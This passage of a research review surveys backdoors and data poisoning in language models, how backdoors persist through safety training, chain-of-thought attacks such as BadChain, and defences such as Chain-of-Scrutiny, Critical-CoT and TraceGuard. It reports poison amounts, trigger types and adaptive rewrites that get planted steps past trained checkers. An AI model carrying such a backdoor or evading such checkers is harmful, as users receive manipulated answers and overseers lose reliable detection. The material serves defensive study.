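In the replication, the backdoor returned when the pirate models were trained to speak normally again. A backdoor with a success rate of zero after safety training can therefore be suppressed but still present in the weights.

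Other safety training has worked better. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) implanted a backdoor in Llama 3 8B and in Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Poisoning 2% of the refusal examples (about 90) was enough for an attack success rate above 90%. Clean preference training cut the rate to almost zero at every size. In the Llama 70B replication, which used hundreds of thousands of training examples, more backdoor training generally made the backdoor harder to remove. The amount of poison may therefore explain part of the difference between these results and those of *Sleeper Agents*.

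Sanderson and colleagues argue that clean preference training deactivates the backdoor rather than removing it, because the attack succeeds when they also poison the preference data. But in those tests, the second round of poisoning began while the first backdoor was still active, so it may have preserved the backdoor instead of reviving it. In Llama, later poisoning did not reactivate the backdoor after a clean round of training. Size did matter in one set-up, where poisoned preference training preserved the backdoor in the larger models but not in the 1.7B model.

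How an attacker implants a backdoor can reverse the size trend. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) measured how much of a backdoor survived further training on clean data. With one standard method, up to 91% survived in a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model but only 4% in a 1.5-billion-parameter one. With a method that edits the weights directly, larger models retained more, although the attack worked only about half the time.

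A small replication on a personal blog, also titled *Sleeper Agents* (2026), almost completely removed a backdoor from Qwen models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. But the data used to remove it paired the trigger with normal answers, so the result mainly shows that removal is easy for someone who knows the trigger.

### The same poison in three sizes of agent

The clearest evidence that size increases vulnerability comes from Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained three sizes of Qwen3 from scratch on the same 100 billion tokens, with 0.1% poison, and then trained each model on clean data to carry out computer tasks as an agent. The backdoor made the agent issue an attacker's command. The trigger was either ordinary text that a user's request might contain or a rare string that an attacker would have to insert. The table shows the percentage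 of triggered prompts on which at least one of 32 attempts succeeded.

| Parameters | Ordinary text | Rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1 | 2.1 |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9 | 4.0 |
| 4 billion | 92.7 | 10.5 |

The rate for a single attempt is lower. If attempts at the same prompt are independent, the average for the ordinary trigger could be as low as 0.4%, 2% and 8% for the three sizes. The gap between the smallest and largest models is still large.

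Before the clean training, the attack rarely worked on models of any size, because they had not yet learned the format of a conversation. The experiment therefore does not fully show whether a small model failed to learn the backdoor or learned it and then lost it. Hu, Hu and colleagues suspect that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through later training. In the largest model, the success rate changed little during the later stages of clean training, from 92.0% after the first stage to 92.7% after the last.

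They used about 500,000 poisoned documents, far more than the 250 that Souly and colleagues needed to make models output gibberish. With 2,500 documents, the rare string worked on only 1.4% of prompts in the largest model, compared with 20.0% in the matching run with the full amount of poison. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoor survived safety training, so 250 documents may not be enough to compromise a finished assistant.

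### Learning a backdoor and reasoning past it

These experiments provide little evidence about whether a model would use reasoning to overcome a backdoor once the trigger appeared. Gibberish and a repeated phrase contain no faulty step for the model to find, and Souly and colleagues' main test used models with no assistant training. In the formula from the first section, uptake (r) rises when a backdoor is easier to implant, but correction (c) remains unknown. A large model might learn a planted step from very few examples and still abandon it in most of its traces.

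Removing a backdoor through safety training would not settle the question either. Safety training changes the model's weights, whereas self-correction leaves the backdoor in place and has to happen again in every trace. A model could keep its backdoor after safety training and still correct the planted step when it reasons, or lose the backdoor without getting better at spotting bad reasoning. The high recovery rates of large models in von Recum and colleagues' tests measure only self-correction.

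Testing the effect of reasoning ability would require models with the same size and backdoor but different reasoning training. Chaudhari and colleagues came closer to this test than most. With the same poisoned data, attack success rose between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters, but so did benchmark scores, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of size from that of reasoning ability. Results for thinking length were mixed, as the model first corrected a planted conceptual error when its thinking budget grew, then reintroduced the error when the budget grew further.

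## Teaching a model to check for planted steps

Some models in the earlier experiments rejected a bad step only after a nudge, such as an added "Wait". Several defences against chain-of-thought backdoors build on this by telling or training a model to look for planted steps. They are also a test of whether a model can use its reasoning ability to detect those steps.

### Comparing the reasoning with the answer

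*Chain-of-Scrutiny* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2024), an early defence, uses only prompts. The first gives the model one clean example of reasoning that restates the question, examines each option and then chooses. The model answers the user's question in the same way. A second prompt asks a language model, possibly the compromised one, to compare this response with the model's original answer. This checker raises an alarm if the answers differ, or if the reasoning contradicts the original answer or mentions a trigger or a special rule.

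The method assumes that a backdoor is a shortcut from the trigger to the answer, so careful reasoning won't support that answer. This assumption fits the attack in the main tests, which told the model to choose option C whenever the trigger appeared but didn't plant a reasoning step.

The table gives averages over four sets of multiple-choice questions, in percent. "Plain request" means the prompt only asked the model to think step by step.

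| Model | Attacks caught, plain request | Attacks caught, Chain-of-Scrutiny | False alarms, Chain-of-Scrutiny |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 69.4 | 79.8 | 30.1 |
| Llama 3 | 52.7 | 81.9 | 31.4 |
| Gemini | 18.9 | 81.8 | 33.2 |
| GPT-4 | 25.3 | 91.0 | 23.8 |

A plain request to reason exposed far more attacks on GPT-3.5 than on GPT-4. Li and colleagues suggest that such a request doesn't help more advanced models because they follow the attacker's rule too strictly. With the structured example, GPT-4 had the highest detection rate and the fewest false alarms, but the other three models hardly differed.

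On algebra problems, the false-alarm rate was between 57% and 77%, compared with 3% to 28% on the other three sets. Careful reasoning often changes a model's answer to a hard problem, and the defence treats any change as a sign of attack.

Li and colleagues also tested the defence against BadChain, an attack that adds a reasoning step to support a wrong answer. On GSM8K, the defence caught 77% of attacks on GPT-4o and 67% on Gemini, with false alarms on 1% of clean problems. On Letter, it caught 52% on GPT-4o and 38% on Gemini. For these tasks, the detection prompt checked only for mentions of a special rule or condition. The defence worked when the model disclosed the attacker's rule, but it might miss a planted step that resembled ordinary arithmetic.

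### Consistency and warrant

In *Critical-CoT*, Truong and Le (2026) describe a case of Chain-of-Scrutiny failing against BadChain. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, a school problem whose answer was 9 toys. A poisoned example led the model to multiply that answer by five and output 45. When they asked whether its reasoning contradicted its output, the model's response reported no contradiction and described the multiplication rule as arbitrary but consistently applied.

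That reply was correct. Reasoning is consistent if its steps agree with one another and lead to the stated answer, as they do in the shop example. A step is warranted only if the task or an earlier step gives a reason for it. Nothing about boxes of pens is a reason to multiply by 2.1, and a checker can find this fault only by going back to the question.

GPT-OSS's output called the rule arbitrary, so the model had evidently detected the problem, but the prompt covered only contradictions. The original defence also checks for special rules, so it might have caught this attack. Truong and Le's example also used the attacker's poisoned solution in place of the demonstration that the defender is supposed to supply. The failure is therefore better evidence against consistency checks than against Chain-of-Scrutiny as a whole. In their wider tests on GPT-OSS, Chain-of-Scrutiny reduced BadChain's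 success rate from 87–90% to 60–64%.

Warrant is also harder to judge because it depends on which instructions count. If the shop's chatbot had an instruction in its system prompt to add 10% tax, multiplying by 1.1 would be warranted even if the customer never mentioned tax. DarkMind's hidden rules are also in the system prompt. A checker given only the question would flag both the tax step and any step that follows the hidden rules, while one that treats the system prompt as legitimate would accept both.

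### Training a model to name the planted step

Critical-CoT trains a model to look for unwarranted steps. Truong and Le first gave Qwen3 poisoned prompts and a detailed instruction to find any operation that the problem didn't require. In its replies, Qwen3 named the suspicious step and, where possible, the trigger, then solved the problem from scratch. Truong and Le fine-tuned three models, including Qwen3, on these replies but left out the instruction, so that the models would learn to check without being told.

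When the backdoor is in the weights, the prompt contains no poisoned examples to inspect, so the models learned instead to point out odd phrases in a question and ignore them. Half of the training examples were clean. A second stage used preference training to favour defensive replies over poisoned ones, and normal answers over false alarms.

The tests covered BadChain and a fine-tuned backdoor with similar planted steps, with triggers that were not in the defensive training. The table shows the GSM8K results, in percent, before and after the defence.

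| Model | Clean accuracy | BadChain success | Fine-tuned backdoor success | False alarms after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 43.4 → 42.2 | 83.7 → 0.6 | 83.8 → 0.3 | 1.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 93.9 → 91.7 | 81.9 → 0.4 | 97.9 → 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 97.5 → 96.8 | 86.7 → 0.5 | 98.9 → 0.6 | 0.8 |

The defence almost eliminated both attacks with little loss of accuracy. The shuffling defences from the BadChain study again reduced accuracy far more. Llama 2, by far the weakest reasoner, identified 97.9% of BadChain's planted steps, nearly as many as the other two models. It still answered only 41.8% of the attacked problems correctly, because it could not solve most of them even without the attack.

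A model can evidently learn to leave out a planted step without saying that anything is wrong, and much of the protection may work this way. When Truong and Le trained GPT-OSS with only the preference stage, the model named the planted step in 24.3% of tests but answered 91.7% of attacked problems correctly, almost the same as with both stages (92.2%). The first stage alone produced far more explicit detection (92.6%), but it caused false alarms on 13.4% of clean problems and lowered clean accuracy to 76.5%.

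To test whether the models had only learned to avoid a final multiplication, Truong and Le trained them on arithmetic alone and then gave them multiple-choice questions, where the attack moves the answer to the next option. All three models still named more than 92% of the planted steps, so they had learned something more general.

The evidence that the model checks for planted steps is weaker for the fine-tuned backdoor, because the defence retrains the same weights that contain it. Repeated examples of odd phrases followed by normal answers could overwrite the backdoor without teaching the model to check. Llama 2 named the trigger in 79.0% of the GSM8K tests but followed the planted step in only 0.3%, so in about a fifth of cases it avoided the step without naming the trigger. Ordinary fine-tuning on clean data would be a useful control, but Truong and Le's comparison of defences appears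 to cover only BadChain.

Truong and Le also describe a version without training, which puts the defensive instruction in the prompt. In one example, Qwen3 with a fine-tuned backdoor still multiplied its answer despite the instruction. In another, Llama 2 treated an ordinary mention of Christmas as a trigger. They give no rates for this version, and someone who controls the prompt could remove the instruction.

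### Rewarding warnings

*Thought Purity* (July 2025) trains the model with reinforcement learning instead of prepared replies. It rewards the model for giving correct, well-formatted answers, putting a warning tag before suspicious reasoning, and enclosing the planted step in another pair of tags. It tests this on three models with 8 billion parameters, using BadChain with the same trigger in training and testing. The table gives attack success in percent, averaged over Letter, CSQA, GSM8K and StrategyQA.

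| Model | No defence | Rewards for answers only | Rewards for answers and warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 58.5 | 58.3 | 41.1 |
| R1 Llama 8B | 35.7 | 40.8 | 34.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 75.1 | 79.6 | 72.8 |

The defence barely helped the two long-reasoning models. It helped the ordinary Llama model more, but about two-thirds of that improvement came from the yes-or-no questions in StrategyQA, where attack success fell from 68.5% to 22.8%. Even there, the model answered only 50.5% of attacked questions correctly, no better than guessing.

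Warnings did not reliably lead to correct answers. In some outputs, the model wrote the warning and then followed the planted step. Few outputs both warned of the attack and left out the step.

The difference from Critical-CoT may come from how the models learned. Critical-CoT supplied complete examples of successful detection, whereas *Thought Purity* could reward detection only when the model produced it. *Thought Purity* compared only two attempts at each problem during training, so useful examples may have been scarce. The studies also used different models and settings, so this explanation is tentative.

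Training that rewarded only correct answers increased attack success in nine of the 12 combinations of model and task. But it improved clean accuracy in only five of the 12, so these results are poor evidence about whether better reasoning makes a model easier to attack.

*Thought Purity* reports no false-alarm rate. Its effect on clean accuracy ranged from a loss of 5.0 points to a gain of 5.3.

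### A separate model as the checker

A separate model can do the checking instead of the model under attack. In *TraceGuard*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026), some of whom also worked on DarkMind, trained a second model to read the question, the trace and the answer. It labels every step as supported or unsupported and then gives a verdict on the whole trace. A step that correctly follows from an unsupported one also counts as unsupported.

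The checkers first learned from 4,000 labelled traces. Reinforcement learning then rewarded them for correct verdicts, for finding the right unsupported steps and for verdicts that matched their own labels. This is a direct attempt to teach the checkers to judge whether a step is supported, since a calculation can be correct and still be unsupported.

The next table covers traces with an unauthorised premise, operation or rule, the category that includes BadChain. The scores run from 0 to 100, and both missed attacks and false alarms lower them. A verdict counts as correct only if every step label is also right.

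| Checker | Untrained | With adapted Chain-of-Scrutiny prompt | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 5.9 | 40.4 | 85.8 |
| Qwen3 4B | 69.1 | 66.1 | 94.4 |
| R1 Qwen 7B | 46.2 | 60.3 | 93.9 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 42.2 | 79.8 | 96.8 |

Without training, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored much higher than the 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS. The strict scoring explains part of GPT-OSS's low result, since it scored 73.8 on individual steps. Training raised every model's score above 85 and greatly reduced the differences between them.

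A much stronger model, GPT-5.6-Terra, scored 99.9 with instructions alone. It also generated traces for another experiment in the study, so its score could be inflated if it helped produce the test traces. Even so, the result suggests that a sufficiently capable model needs only a clear description of the task.

Stronger models therefore seem to gain more from instructions, as GPT-4 did with Chain-of-Scrutiny. With training, weaker models can close most of the gap in detection, as Llama 2 did with Critical-CoT. Thought Purity is an exception, because Qwen3 had the highest clean accuracy but remained the easiest model to attack.

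False alarms limit how useful a separate checker would be. The trained Qwen3 checker raised a false alarm on 7.0% of sound traces, the R1 model on 12.0% and the Llama model on 14.1%. If one trace in 1,000 contained a planted step, a 7% false-alarm rate would mean about 70 false alarms for every real attack.

The rate could be higher on long reasoning traces. Guo and colleagues report errors by position over seven steps, but long-reasoning models often write far more steps. False starts in these models' reasoning also caused many false alarms when Foerster and colleagues tried to filter training data. TraceGuard can't inspect hidden reasoning, so a user of a closed model might have no trace to give it.

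Running a trained checker takes modest computing resources. Checkers with 3 to 7 billion parameters needed about 24 to 25 gigabytes of graphics memory and began responding in 28 to 43 milliseconds, compared with 622 milliseconds for GPT-5.6-Terra through a cloud service. A full check takes longer because the checker has to label every step.

### Attack success without a defence

Three of these studies also measured the same type of attack on several undefended models. The table orders the models by GSM8K accuracy where the study gives it. The first three groups show attack success on GSM8K, and the last shows average attack success over Chain-of-Scrutiny's four multiple-choice sets.

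| Attack | Model | Clean accuracy (%) | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadChain, Truong and Le | Llama 2 13B | 43.4 | 83.7 |
| | GPT-OSS-20B | 93.9 | 81.9 |
| | Qwen3-14B | 97.5 | 86.7 |
| Fine-tuned backdoor, Truong and Le | Llama 2 13B | 43.4 | 83.8 |
| | GPT-OSS-20B | 93.9 | 97.9 |
| | Qwen3-14B | 97.5 | 98.9 |
| BadChain, *Thought Purity* | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 73.0 | 83.8 |
| | R1 Llama 8B | 77.0 | 29.4 |
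| | Qwen3 8B | 85.8 | 62.8 |
| Fixed answer, Chain-of-Scrutiny | GPT-3.5 | – | 80.4 |
| | Llama 3 | – | 85.8 |
| | Gemini | – | 93.1 |
| | GPT-4 | – | 100.0 |

BadChain's success rate shows no clear trend with reasoning ability. In Truong and Le's tests, accuracy more than doubled from Llama 2 to Qwen3, while attack success rose by three points. They also report 86.7% attack success for GPT-OSS in another comparison on GSM8K, and the differences between models are no larger than the difference between their two figures for GPT-OSS.

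*Thought Purity* concludes that more intelligent long-reasoning models are easier to manipulate, because Qwen3 was both more accurate and more susceptible than R1 Llama. But those two models come from different families. R1 Llama and Llama 3.1 Instruct make a better comparison, since both derive from the same base model and only R1 Llama had long-reasoning training. Their accuracy on GSM8K was similar, but attacks succeeded far less often on R1 Llama. R1 Llama was also less susceptible on CSQA and StrategyQA, though slightly more susceptible on Letter.

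This is some of the most direct evidence that long-reasoning training can protect a model from BadChain. But the two models also differ in other parts of their training, and the study took no special steps to turn on each model's long reasoning. The attack's high success rate on Qwen3 also shows that such training doesn't guarantee protection.

Attack success rose with accuracy for the fine-tuned backdoor, mostly between Llama 2 and GPT-OSS. GPT-4 was also the most susceptible to the fixed-answer attack, but that attack requires no calculation. Like DarkMind, it tests how faithfully a model follows an instruction. Li and colleagues put the instruction in the system prompt for the GPT models and in the user's prompt for the other two, so the models did not face exactly the same attack.

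### Unfamiliar and adapted attacks

TraceGuard includes the broadest test of unfamiliar attacks. Guo and colleagues trained four checkers only on sound traces and traces in which a hidden condition switched the reasoning, then tested them on unauthorised steps and on answers justified after the fact. These checkers scored 1 to 9 points lower than checkers trained on all three kinds of attack.

Checking transferred less well to new subjects. A Qwen3 checker trained only on commonsense questions scored 48 points lower on symbolic problems than one trained on all subjects. For GPT-OSS, the gap was about 12 points, which suggests that the skill may transfer better in a larger model.

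Critical-CoT worked against new triggers, but all of them were odd or irrelevant phrases. Truong and Le did not test triggers based on a topic or a condition, such as those in DarkMind and in the work of Foerster and colleagues. In those attacks, the question may contain no suspicious phrase. Truong and Le also did not test an attack adapted to their defence, for example one that gives the planted step a plausible justification.

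Guo and colleagues tested TraceGuard against attacks adapted to it. Another language model rewrote each planted trace up to 20 times, with only the checker's decision to accept or reject it as feedback. The rewrites had to keep the attack intact. Both the trained checker and its untrained counterpart had caught every original trace. The rewrites eventually got past the trained Qwen3 checker in 26.7% of attempts and the trained Llama checker in 37.9%, compared with 80.0% and 88.0% for the untrained versions. So an attacker who can keep trying would still get many planted steps past a trained checker.

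In a second test, the attacker used the checker's internal calculations to choose a string of text to add to the trace. This fooled the trained checkers only 1.1% to 2.2% of the time. An attacker with less access to the checker did much better by rewriting the steps, so the low rate probably reflects the weakness of adding a string rather than the strength of the checkers.
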